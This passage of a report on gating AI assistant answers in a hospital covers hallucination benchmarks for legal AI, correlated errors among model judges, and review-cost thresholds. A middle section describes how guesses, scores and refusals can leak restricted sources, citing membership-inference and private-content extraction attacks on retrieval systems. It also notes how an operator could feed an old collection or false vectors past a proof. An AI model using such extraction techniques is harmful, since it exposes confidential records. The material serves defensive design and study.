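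Westlaw's answers were also the longest, so they contained more claims that could be wrong. Some relied on overruled cases without citing them. The researchers suspected that the tool added citations in a second pass and left out cases marked as overruled, which would make the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

These figures describe old products. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for the same reason. Later studies measured different things:

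- In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 research questions. The four products scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). One vendor, Alexi, claimed 80% accuracy against 71% for the lawyers in a press release on Business Wire. But the market leaders did not take part, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out.
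- Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law. Westlaw's tool for comparing states was right on 58% and LexisNexis's on 64%, where answering "yes" every time would score 50%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. Some of them had also built the tool that scored best.
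- The eight systems that Das and colleagues tested were research set-ups, not commercial products. On the two bodies of law they used, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

None of these repeats the 2024 test on current versions of the same products, so they don't establish a trend. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. It also cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count could rise as more people use the tools, even if each answer became more reliable.

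### Using one language model to check another

One objection to using a language model to verify another is that the second model can misread the protocol, fill gaps from its own memory or make the same mistake as the first. Its approval would then look like independent confirmation. Magesh and colleagues rejected letting legal tools check themselves and graded by hand instead. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note in *Faithfulness metric fusion* that several studies found models over-confident in judging text to be faithful to its source.

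The objection is strong when a model is asked whether an answer is reliable, but weaker when it is asked whether Section 3 supports a maximum of 4,000 mg, because people can label the correct answers to questions like the second and count the model's mistakes. Labels can also improve a checker. Malin and colleagues fitted a combination of automatic scores to human judgments, and the combination matched those judgments more closely in every domain they tested, though they had only 100 judgments per domain.

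The hospital should use ordinary software for exact questions, such as whether a quotation appears in the protocol or which version is current. To test the checker on other questions, two pharmacists could separately label the same 200 claims, each paired with a passage. Half the claims would be unsupported by their passages, and many would involve doses. If the checker caught 77 of the 100 unsupported claims, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 84%.

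The pharmacists should also look again wherever the checker disagrees with them. Afane and colleagues examined apparent errors by the best tool in their study and found that many were omissions in the answer key, which government lawyers had compiled. Correcting the key raised that tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

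## Checking grounding when the sources must stay hidden

A grounding score is most convincing when the reader can open the source and find the sentence that supports the answer, but some sources have to stay closed to the person asking. The text may be secret, and so may the source location, which means anything that reveals where a source is held, who supplied it, or that it exists. For example, the file path "Pharmacy/Investigations/Ward 7" could suggest to staff that Ward 7 is under investigation, even if they can't open the file.

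Suppose the hospital has a restricted protocol on missing opioids. It tells ward staff to report a missing ampoule to the duty pharmacist within 30 minutes, which anyone may know. It also says the pharmacy starts a covert audit of a ward after three losses in 30 days. Most staff aren't allowed to know about the audits, because a thief who knew the limit could stay below it. A nurse may need an answer from this protocol without being allowed to see its title, its path or the text around the relevant sentence.

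### Who may learn what

Four parties have different claims on the information.

| Party | In the hospital | May learn | Has no need to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker | The nurse | The reporting rule, and perhaps what kind of source it comes from | The protocol's title, its location and the audit rule |
| Operator | The team or supplier that runs the assistant | Whatever the assistant has to process | Readable protocols, if secure hardware can process them instead |
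| Source owner | The pharmacy | How often answers use its protocol, and which ones misstate it | Which nurse asked |
| Outside auditor | An inspector | The sources behind a sample of answers, or a proof about them | The rest of the collection |

The asker usually has to trust the operator, who may have reasons to cut corners. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operator of a search service could use an old copy of the collection, search less thoroughly than promised, or favour some results over others. Any of these would be hard for the asker to notice, because they see only the results.

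### How a score gives away a source

Suppose someone who has never opened the protocol writes, "The pharmacy audits a ward after three losses in a month, doesn't it?" If the assistant agrees and the screen shows a grounding score of 0.95, that person now has good reason to think that the protocol exists and that the number is three.

The odds rule can be used to calculate how much the score reveals about the hidden source. In the tests by Hobbs and Hinson, a "supported" verdict from their combined system made the odds that a claim was supported 3.6 times as high. If a guess has a 20% chance of matching the protocol, its odds are 1 to 4, and that verdict raises them to 3.6 to 4, or a 47% chance. A better checker that multiplied the odds by 20 would raise the chance to 83%. Improving the checker therefore makes the leak worse, because someone submitting guesses can learn more from each verdict.

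Other outputs also leak information about the hidden sources. "Contradicted" reveals that a record exists and conflicts with the guess, while "not addressed" does not. A refusal such as "You don't have access to that document" confirms that the document exists, and a count of matching sources can too.

Researchers have found similar leaks in systems that show no score. According to *E-MIA* (2026), someone who already has a document may be able to tell from an assistant's replies whether its collection includes that document. For internal policies, even that fact can be sensitive. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot showed that this can work with only a paraphrase of the text (*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, 2026). Chen, Wang and colleagues identified private content within replies with over 90% accuracy when the collection covered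 one field and 80% when it covered several (*Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, 2026).

*E-MIA* argues that the risk depends mainly on whether the assistant can draw on details specific to the document. Those details also make an answer easy to check, so removing them would weaken the hospital's grounding check. Some defences reduce the leak without removing the source. *DCMI* (2025) found that inference worked less well against a system that compressed the retrieved text, and proposed reducing passages to short factual statements before the model answers. But compression could drop a condition such as "for adults over 50 kg", so the hospital would have to measure accuracy again.

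The hospital can look for leaks by running two copies of the assistant, one with the restricted protocol and one without. Testers with an ordinary nurse's access ask both copies the same questions several times and compare the replies, scores, routes and response times. A nurse could notice any consistent difference, and the source owner can decide whether it matters.

### Seven ways to handle a restricted source

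| Design | What the asker learns about the source | What the design establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only against sources the asker may read | Nothing, if the access filter works | That an open source supports the answer | Some correct answers are missing or look unsupported |
| Internal checker that returns a route and no number | A hint, because a release suggests agreement | Nothing beyond the operator's word | The asker has to trust the operator |
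| Opaque identifier | That a source exists | That someone with access can trace the source | A lookup table that the hospital must protect |
| Description without identity | The source's type, age and reliability | Nothing until someone checks the description | A precise description can identify the source |
| Auditor with access | An error rate for a sample of answers | How often sources supported the sampled answers | Skilled reviewers' time, and another party that sees the sources |
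| Secure hardware | Whatever the program outputs | That a known program ran | Special equipment, and trust in its maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whatever the search result reveals | That the search followed agreed rules on a fixed collection | Computing time and specialist software |

The hospital can combine these. An internal checker could show the nurse a description, for example, while an auditor reviews a sample each month.

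### Scoring only against what the asker may read

In the simplest design, the nurse's login determines which protocols the assistant can retrieve, and the checker uses the same set. Both steps need this filter because if the hospital restricted only the checker, the assistant could still read the opioid protocol and give the nurse the audit limit, with a low score beside it. The hospital also needs to filter saved answers by login, or the assistant might give a nurse an answer that it wrote for a pharmacist.

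This design prevents the leak but can make a wrong answer look well supported. If an old ward poster gives the end of the shift as the deadline for reporting losses, an answer that repeats it will score well even though the deadline in the restricted protocol is 30 minutes. The hospital should measure pass rates separately for each level of access, because the checker has less evidence when a nurse asks than when a pharmacist does.

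The source owner can help by writing a short version for wider release, which US intelligence agencies call a tearline. *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, instructs agencies to write tearlines at the lowest classification level that still protects sensitive data, sources and methods.

### Returning a route and no number

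An internal checker can read every protocol but show the asker only which of the gate's three routes the answer took. This reveals less than a two-decimal score, which can take 101 values. But if the gate releases 90% of guesses that match the protocol and 30% of those that don't, a release triples the odds that a guess matches, which is nearly as informative as the "supported" verdict above.

For the most sensitive topics, the hospital can choose the route before it checks the answer. Every question about investigations would get the same message and go to the pharmacy, whether the guess was right, wrong or about something that no protocol mentions. Nobody could then learn anything about the guess from the route, but staff with ordinary questions on those topics would have to wait. The rule has to depend on the question's subject, because a message that appeared only when the search found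 a restricted document would reveal that the document exists.

### Identifiers and descriptions

An opaque identifier such as "Source 7Q4K" means nothing to the nurse, but a pharmacist with access can use it to look up the protocol. US intelligence agencies use a similar method under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206). When an agency prepares a less sensitive copy of a report, it may keep a standard identifier as the only detail about a source.

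The hospital should generate its identifiers at random. If software calculated them from titles, anyone could check a guessed title by calculating its identifier. A new identifier for each answer is safest, because a permanent one would show staff which answers come from the same document.

A source descriptor describes a source's quality without identifying the source. ODNI's *ICD 206* defines it as a brief account of factors that affect the source's quality or credibility, including its accuracy, age, access to the information, motivation, possible bias and expertise. For an intelligence source, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document, and if they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. The directive dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and ODNI still lists it. *ICD 203*, ODNI's directive on analytic standards,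 also requires descriptors. Journalists do something similar when they attribute a claim to "an official who attended the meeting" and leave out the name.

For the opioid answer, the descriptor might be "Current internal protocol, approved by a hospital department and reviewed within the past year." The hospital should build the descriptor from fixed fields in its document register, because a language model might add a revealing detail or overstate the source's quality if it wrote the descriptor.

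A descriptor can also be so precise that it reveals the source. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 protocols, 900 of them reviewed within the past year. If 120 of those 900 came from the pharmacy, and only one of the 120 is about missing medicines, a descriptor that gives the review period, department and topic identifies the protocol as clearly as its title would. The hospital could reject any descriptor that fits fewer than 50 documents.

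Agencies don't rely on descriptors alone. Under ICD 206, when an analyst leaves details out of a citation, enough must remain for someone to find the source on an authorised system, and the agency keeps the fully sourced version as its record. Before a report goes to the public, the agency removes the sourcing information. The hospital shouldn't raise an answer's trust score for having a good descriptor until someone with access has checked it.

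### Auditors and secure hardware

An auditor with access to the hidden sources can check whether they support the answers. The auditor should choose which answers to check, because the operator could pick ones that make the system look good. Suppose the auditor checks 200 randomly chosen answers and finds that the sources support 190. The hospital can tell all staff that the support rate was 95%, with a plausible range of 91% to 97%, without naming a document. But a nurse can't determine from this rate whether a particular answer is one of the unsupported 5%.

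Secure hardware can show that the operator ran the agreed checks. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides data from the machine's owner and can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. The hospital could run its checker in one so that an outside supplier couldn't read the protocols or secretly replace the checker with a cheaper one.

As Qiu and colleagues point out, the hospital would then have to trust the hardware maker and the system that verifies the signed statements. The approach also has to protect every query, including those that nobody disputes. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) add in *ZKPROV* that these environments remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

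### How a proof of retrieval works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Here the statement is that an agreed search of a fixed collection returned a particular result. The system designed by Qiu and colleagues works as follows:

1. The operator converts each record into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
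2. It publishes a commitment to the collection, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them.
3. When a question arrives, the operator converts it into a vector too. It finds the groups of stored vectors nearest to the question, scores the records in those groups and returns the best few.
4. If someone challenges the result, the operator creates a proof that this search, run on the committed collection, gives exactly that result.
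5. The challenger's software checks the proof against the commitment, the question's vector and the result. It doesn't need the collection.

A commitment has to be binding, so that the operator can't change the collection afterwards, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the contents from the code. The usual tool is a hash function, h, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. For four protocols, A to D, the operator hashes each one, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until one remains:

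**root = h( h(h(A), h(B)), h(h(C), h(D)) )**

This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the root is the commitment. Changing one word in C would change the root. To show that C belongs to the collection, the operator needs only C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. With a million records, the operator would need C and about 20 fingerprints. An ordinary check would reveal C to the verifier, but a zero-knowledge proof can include the same check while keeping C hidden.

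The proof takes far longer than the search because the operator has to express the search as a fixed set of equations. An ordinary program follows one branch when it reaches a decision, while the equations have to cover both. Sorting is especially expensive, so Qiu and colleagues sort the results outside the proof and then prove two simpler facts: the sorted list has the same entries as the original, and the best results come first. For original entries xᵢ and sorted entries yᵢ, the first check is:

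**∏(α − xᵢ) = ∏(α − yᵢ)**

Here ∏ means multiply all the terms together, and α is a random number from an enormous range. If the distances are 5, 2 and 9 and the sorted list is 2, 5 and 9, the two sides match for every α. If the operator changed the 9 to a 7, the two sides would match only when α was 2 or 5. This method and a similar one for table lookups made proving up to 22 times faster than doing everything inside the equations.

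The proof hides the collection but not the search result. If the search returned the text of the opioid protocol, the verifier could read it, so the operator would have to return an identifier instead. In this system, the identifier is part of the committed record and can't change until the operator publishes a new version of the collection, so a verifier could see when two answers used the same protocol.

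### How long the proofs take

Several groups have published proof systems and tested them on large collections. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) and *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prove that a search was done correctly when the vectors are arranged in groups. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) do the same for a graph, where the search moves step by step to vectors closer to the question.

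| System | Collection | Time to prove one search |
|---|---|---|
| zkRAG, by Jiang and colleagues | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 50 s, on one processor thread |
| VeriRAG, by Lin and colleagues | 37 GB dataset | 96 s |
| VERIF, by Zhang and colleagues | 32 million vectors of image features | 5.90 s |
| VERIF | 8 million vectors of 768 numbers | 11.57 s |
| Atlas, by Avramov and colleagues | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 0.80 s |
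| Atlas | 100 million vectors of 128 numbers | 1.98 s |
| Atlas | 1 million vectors of 960 numbers | 36.66 s |

Checking a proof is much faster. It took 3 seconds for VeriRAG, 0.62 to 1.48 seconds for VERIF and 0.04 to 1.94 seconds for Atlas.

The proving times come from different machines and settings, so the table isn't a ranking. For example, Atlas ran on a 96-core processor. When Avramov and colleagues limited Atlas to one thread and matched the search settings, it took 18.6 seconds, compared with 51.5 seconds for zkRAG on a similar processor. They ran that comparison to evaluate their own system.

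Atlas's proving time increased far more with longer vectors than with a larger collection. Using a hundred times as many vectors raised it from 0.80 to 1.98 seconds, while going from 128 to 960 numbers per vector raised it to 36.66 seconds. Part of that increase came from the wider search that the longer vectors needed to reach the same accuracy.

If the hospital's vectors have 768 numbers each, the second VERIF row gives the closest estimate. At 11.57 seconds each, proofs for all 1,000 daily searches would take 3.2 hours of computing, while proofs for only 20 challenged answers would take less than four minutes. The hospital's collection is probably much smaller than eight million passages, which should reduce these times. The nurse wouldn't have to wait, because the operator can create the proof after the answer has gone out.

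A search method that is easier to prove may also be less accurate. In tests by Avramov and colleagues, the system from Qiu and colleagues found the true nearest vector at most half the time. Atlas was set up to find it more than 90% of the time.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of correct retrieval doesn't show that the source is true or that the answer follows from it. If the hospital commits to a collection that still contains last month's isolation protocol, the proof is valid even though the assistant gives the outdated answer of 48 hours. If the collection has the current protocol but the assistant misreads it, the proof is still valid because it covers only the search.

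It also doesn't show whether the collection is current and complete. Qiu and colleagues rely on other systems, such as a signed bulletin or a public log, to establish which commitment is current. Avramov and colleagues treat the quality of the index as a separate question, so an operator could build an index that makes one protocol hard to reach and still produce a valid proof for every search. Even with a well-built index, a fast approximate search can miss the best passage. These proofs also don't stop someone from confirming a guess about a restricted record, and proving that the record matched would make the confirmation more convincing.

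In most of these systems, the operator can read the question, which may worry a nurse who asks what to do about a colleague suspected of theft. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide both the question and the collection by splitting the search between two servers that must not share information with each other. Searches of about a million records take seconds, but the returned identifiers still reveal something about the collection.

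ZKPROV, by Namazi and colleagues, proves a link between a model and an authorised training dataset without revealing the dataset or the model's parameters. This could help a hospital that allows only models trained on approved records. But the nurse couldn't use it to check whether any protocol supports the 30-minute rule, since a model can give an unsupported answer whatever data it learned from.

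### Proving the result of a faithfulness test

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, extend proofs from the search to a test of whether the answer stays close to the retrieved text. As the model writes its answer, the system records the model's internal state at the most distinctive words and averages it into one vector, a. A separate model turns the retrieved text into another vector, e, and a simple formula converts e to the same format as a. The test then measures the distance between them:

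**D = √[(a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e)]**

The matrix Σ describes how vectors vary in a small calibration set. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to differences in directions where the vectors normally vary little. If D is above a threshold, the system marks the answer as possibly unsupported.

In one set of examples, the answer was always "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality" and the threshold was about 5.4. The distance was 3.2 when the source reported a significant reduction and 7.8 when it reported no effect. When the source said only that researchers had evaluated the therapy in 100 patients, the distance was 5.9, just above the threshold.

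On medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the test had an AUC of 0.942 and took 0.77 milliseconds. GPT-4o, used as a judge, had an AUC of 0.948 and took about 5.3 seconds. This task was fairly easy because the researchers created the unsupported cases by replacing the evidence with contradictory text. On a harder task, separating full from partial support on questions that combine several facts, the test's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86 across four models. The painkiller answer, with its unsupported maximum dose, is a case of partial support.

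Creating a proof of the test took about 11 milliseconds, compared with seconds for a search, because the proof covers only the distance calculation and the comparison with the threshold. It doesn't cover the model run that produced the vector a or the conversion that produced the vector e. Unless something else ties these vectors to the real answer and source, an operator could enter false ones and still get a valid proof. Yu and colleagues also state that the proof doesn't show how well the test detects unsupported answers, and that an answer faithful to a false source will pass. The method needs access to the model's internal state, and they tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

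### The opioid protocol under three designs

Suppose the assistant receives two messages. A nurse asks, "A morphine ampoule is missing. Whom do I tell, and how soon?" Someone else writes, "The pharmacy audits a ward after three losses in a month, doesn't it?" The hospital's open medicines policy tells staff to report losses to the duty pharmacist but gives no deadline.

| Design | Reply to the nurse | Reply to the guess |
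|---|---|---|
| Score only against open sources | "Tell the duty pharmacist", with a link to the open policy | "The available policies don't cover this", whatever number the person guesses |
| Internal checker with a route and a description | "Tell the duty pharmacist within 30 minutes", with a general description of the source | The fixed message for all questions about investigations |
| Internal checker plus a proof of retrieval | The same answer and description, with a proof available to an inspector | The same fixed message, with no proof |

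If the assistant uses only open sources, both replies are safe, but the nurse doesn't learn the deadline and may wait until the end of the shift. The pharmacy can fix this by adding one sentence to the open policy: "Report a missing controlled drug to the duty pharmacist within 30 minutes." The assistant can then give the full answer, and the nurse can read the source.

With the internal checker, the nurse gets the deadline without any change to the policy but has to trust that the hospital ran the check. The fixed message takes some staff time. If a pharmacist spent four minutes on each of five questions a day about investigations, that would be 20 minutes a day.

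The proof would help an inspector who suspected the operator of searching an old or altered collection. It would show that the search returned the record labelled 7Q4K from the collection the hospital had committed to. It wouldn't show that the record contains the 30-minute figure, so someone with access would still have to read the record to check.

For this question, the hospital should put the reporting rule in the open policy, because the rule was never secret. For instructions that staff need but the source owner can't publish, it can use the internal checker and have an auditor review a sample. Proofs are worth adding if the auditor doesn't trust the operator to run the search honestly.

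## Combining the checks and setting the thresholds

The hospital now has three results for each answer: how many fresh attempts agreed with it, whether the model kept it when challenged, and which of its claims the protocol supports. The gate combines these into one trust score and compares it with a threshold.

### Three ways to combine the checks

The simplest method is a weighted average. The hospital might give agreement a weight of 0.4, the challenge 0.2 and grounding 0.4. Suppose the assistant answers "48 hours" from last month's isolation protocol. It repeats this answer in every fresh attempt and keeps it when challenged, so the answer scores 1 on agreement and 1 on the challenge. The current protocol contradicts the answer, so it scores 0 on grounding. Its weighted average is 0.60.

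Now suppose the assistant correctly answers a vaguely worded question about visiting hours. Three of the five fresh attempts agree (0.6), the assistant changes its answer when challenged (0), and the protocol supports the original answer (1). The average is 0.64. The two answers get almost the same score, although the protocol supports only one of them.

A blocking rule avoids this problem. The hospital names some checks as critical, and the gate never releases an answer that fails one of them, whatever its other results. However, a false alarm from any critical check blocks a correct answer. The rule also doesn't rank the answers that pass, so the hospital can't adjust coverage by moving a threshold. It works best with checks that software can do almost without error, such as whether a quotation appears in the protocol, whether the cited version is current, and whether the arithmetic is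 correct.

The third method is to train a model on answers that people have already graded. Logistic regression is a common choice:

**ln(odds of being right) = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃**

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the results of the three checks. Training chooses b and the weights to fit the graded outcomes. Raising s₁ from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by e to the power w₁, so this is the odds rule with learned multipliers.

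*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compares four trained combinations of confidence scores with single scores, using answers from four language models on nine datasets. One combination was a weighted average, with weights tuned on graded answers. The best combination had a higher AUC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. Some gains were small, such as 0.01 to 0.02 on programming tasks. On one set of maths problems, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) reached an AUC of 0.90 for two of the language models, while the weighted average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86.

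Gains appeared with as few as 100 graded answers, and logistic regression usually levelled off at 200 to 300. Chauhan and colleagues judged logistic regression the best balance of performance and stability. They picked both the best single score and the best combination after seeing the results, so a hospital choosing in advance might see a different gap between the two. None of their scores used source documents, so the study didn't measure how much a grounding check would add.

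The hospital could also include the assistant's past record as an input. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) adds information on whether the model answered similar earlier questions correctly. But a trained scoring model uses any input that predicts the grades, including surface features. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) includes the length of the student's answer among its inputs. Using length may be reasonable for marking schoolwork, but it could raise the hospital's scores for padded answers.

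A sensible design uses the blocking rule for a few critical checks and logistic regression for the rest. The "48 hours" answer then fails outright, and the visiting-hours answer gets a score based on the outcomes of similar past answers.

### Checks that share errors

When two checks agree, the combined score can stay the same or rise, depending on how they are combined. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) explains that averaging gives a compromise between the inputs, while rules that multiply them raise confidence when several sources agree. Suppose each of two checks alone would triple the hospital's odds, from 17:3 (85%) to 17:1 (94%). Averaging the two results gives 94%. Tripling the odds twice gives 51:1 (98%), but that is justified only if the second check would catch the first check's mistakes as readily as any others.

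Language models often do not meet this condition. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as the right answer. Kohli then applied the same correction for correlated errors that limits the value of repeated attempts.

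The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human readers also disagree about some of these sentence pairs, so the panel's accuracy might be higher on clearer questions.

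*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in a panel of ten models, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

The hospital can avoid overcounting by measuring each check only on answers that passed the previous one, as it does for flip rates. Suppose that, when challenged on all 1,000 answers, the model keeps 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Passing the challenge then seems to multiply the odds that an answer is right by 4. Applying that factor to the 810 answers that passed the blind re-solve would give odds of 68 to 1, an error rate of 1.4%.

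But the model keeps 18 of the 45 wrong answers in that group and only 12 of the other 105. The right multiplier is therefore 2, which makes the true error rate 2.9%, twice the first estimate.

Logistic regression makes much of this correction automatically if the hospital trains it on all the checks together. If two checks always give the same result and either one alone should have a multiplier of 3, the model can give each a multiplier of about 1.7, for a combined multiplier of about 3.

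Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates when a panel's judges are likely to share an error and checks the claims they accepted in those cases against sources. For the hospital, the source is the current protocol.

### What recalibration changes

Recalibration adjusts scores so that they match observed outcomes. Platt scaling, a common method, fits two numbers, a and b, to graded answers:

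**new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b**

Suppose the hospital's scores are too confident, and the fit gives a = 0.6 and b = 0. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.94, 0.90 becomes 0.79, and 0.60 becomes 0.56. The order of the answers stays the same, so the hospital can release the same answers by moving its threshold from 0.90 to 0.79.

Recalibration matters when the hospital compares a score with a limit based on costs, but not when it picks a threshold by counting the errors above it. An answer scored 0.99 appears to have a 1% chance of being wrong, but recalibration raises that estimate to 6%, which may be enough to justify a review.

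Trained scores often need calibration because developers change the mix of right and wrong answers during training. Alves and Vermeersch gave correct answers less weight, and their trained score came out too low. After Platt scaling, every method they tested had a calibration error of at most 0.02, so the methods differed mainly in how well they ranked answers.

Recalibrating scores separately for each type of question can change how the answers rank overall. If a score of 0.90 becomes 0.79 for dose questions and 0.93 for ward policy questions, two answers that were tied now have different ranks. This can improve the ranking, but each type needs enough graded answers of its own.

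### When a review is worth its cost

Let P be the probability that an answer is wrong, R the cost of a review, E the cost of an error that reaches staff, and q the share of errors that reviewers catch. The expected costs are:

- Release: P × E
- Review: R + P × (1 − q) × E

The second term under review covers the errors that reviewers miss. Review is cheaper when R is less than P × q × E, which gives the rule:

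**review when P > R ÷ (E × q)**

Suppose a review takes four minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $4, and an average error costs $100. If reviewers catch every error, the threshold is 4 ÷ 100, or 4%. If they catch 70%, it rises to 4 ÷ 70, or 5.7%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the hospital doesn't need an exact price for an error if it can agree that an error costs about 25 times as much as a review.

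The first three rows below are the groups left after the blind re-solve and the challenge. The last row shows the 810 answers that passed the re-solve, before the challenge split them.

| Group | Share wrong | Cost if released | Cost if perfect reviewers check it | Cost if reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 630 that passed both checks | 2.9% | $1,800 | $2,520 | $3,060 |
| 180 that changed when challenged | 15% | $2,700 | $720 | $1,530 |
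| 190 that failed the re-solve | 55% | $10,500 | $760 | $3,910 |
| 810 before the challenge | 5.6% | $4,500 | $3,240 | $4,590 |

Only the decision about the 810 depends on how accurate the reviewers are, because their error rate of 5.6% falls between the two thresholds. The hospital should review them all if reviewers are perfect but release them if reviewers catch 70% of errors, although in the second case the difference is only $90. Under either assumption, the gate should release the 630 and review the other two groups. When reviewers are less accurate, each review prevents less harm, so fewer answers are worth reviewing.

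The challenge reduces costs by splitting this borderline group. With 70% reviewers, releasing the 810 answers and reviewing the other 190 costs $8,410 a day, while releasing only the 630 and reviewing the other 370 costs $7,240. That saves $1,170 a day, or about $1.44 for each of the 810 challenges, so the challenge is worthwhile if a model call costs less than that.

The cost of an error can be far from the average. Giving an old pharmacy extension number might cost $5, so with the same reviewers the threshold would be 114% and a review would never be worth the money. A wrong dose might cost $2,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.29%. Even the best group has an error rate ten times that, so every dose answer should go to a pharmacist unless a further check can bring its risk down.

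The rule also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. If they did this to 1% of right answers, the 5.7% threshold would rise to about 7%.

### How much a gate can release at 95% accuracy

An organisation can set an accuracy target instead of putting a price on errors, then measure coverage, the share of answers it can accept while meeting that target. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, coverage at a 95% target was 62.1% with the internal-state classifier, 22.7% with the next-best method and zero with the model's stated confidence.

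The second-best method was a classifier that used only the text of the passage, question and answer. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the best method, but AUC understates the gap under a strict target because it summarises the whole ranking. Meeting a strict target depends on the highest-scoring answers, and too many of the classifier's were wrong.

The leading method also made better use of reviewers' time. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it held back were wrong, compared with 24% of those the runner-up held back and 19% of all answers.

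Coverage dropped sharply on the six datasets the classifier had not trained on, where it could release only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy. That was a best case, because the researchers chose the new threshold using the same answers they tested it on. The other methods released at most 0.4%. The model got only 65% of these questions right, compared with 81% before, so there were more errors to remove, which explains part of the drop.

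These results all come from one model with two billion parameters, and the original questions were mostly from SQuAD. The model also scored its own answers, and a larger one might judge answers better. The study left out methods that sample repeated answers, so it doesn't show how a blind re-solve would compare. Egen AI, the consulting company that employs the researchers, funded the work.

### A moderation gate and its cost formula

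Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a gate for content moderation, where a model decides whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence. The model can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". "Inconclusive evidence" is for missing or ambiguous material, such as a video without a transcript, and "inconclusive definition" is for cases the policy doesn't clearly cover.

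A second model combines these labels with the first model's token probabilities and stated confidence to predict whether that model's decision is right. For GPT-4o mini on text, this raised the AUC from 0.84 for the best single signal to 0.93. On videos, the AUC rose for some models but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The two "inconclusive" labels also help with routing. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using unclear policies to prompt changes to the guidelines. The hospital could do something similar. If the assistant can't find the children's isolation rule, someone needs to find it. If two current protocols conflict, their owners need to fix them, because otherwise each time a nurse asks, the question will trigger another review.

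The reported savings are less convincing. For GPT-4o mini on text, the study gives a cost of $38 for the trained gate and $132 for the best single signal, a saving of 71%. Its formula is:

**cost = missed errors × E + caught errors × (R − E) + needless reviews × R**

Catching an error already saves money because the error no longer counts as missed. Subtracting E in the second term counts that saving twice. The paper describes the result as a cost relative to releasing everything, but a relative cost would leave out the first term.

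In the published figures, releasing every answer, including 150 errors, costs $127, or about $0.85 per error. A review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error, or $0.54. At that rate, the trained gate's 148 reviews alone should cost about $80, more than twice the gate's reported total.

The following recalculation is mine and does not appear in the study. The published accuracy scores and review counts are consistent with a test set of 900 cases and the outcomes below. Plain cost counts each missed error as 1 and each review as 0.64.

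| Policy | Errors missed | Errors caught | Needless reviews | Plain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Best single signal | 33 | 117 | 214 | 245 |
| Trained gate | 45 | 105 | 43 | 140 |

The trained gate's saving over the best single signal falls from 71% to 43%, and its saving over releasing every answer is only 7%. A review cost of 0.68 reproduces the published gate totals more closely and gives savings of 44% and 3%. With either figure, the trained gate costs only slightly less than releasing every answer, and the single-signal gate costs far more.

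The double credit also halves the chance of error at which a review seems worthwhile. A review that costs 64% as much as an error is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 64%, but the study's formula sets the threshold at 32%. The researchers tuned their thresholds with this formula, so a gate tuned without the double credit might save more than these figures suggest. At the hospital, the same mistake would lower the 4% threshold to 2% and send the 630 safest answers to review, at a cost of $2,520 instead of $1,800.

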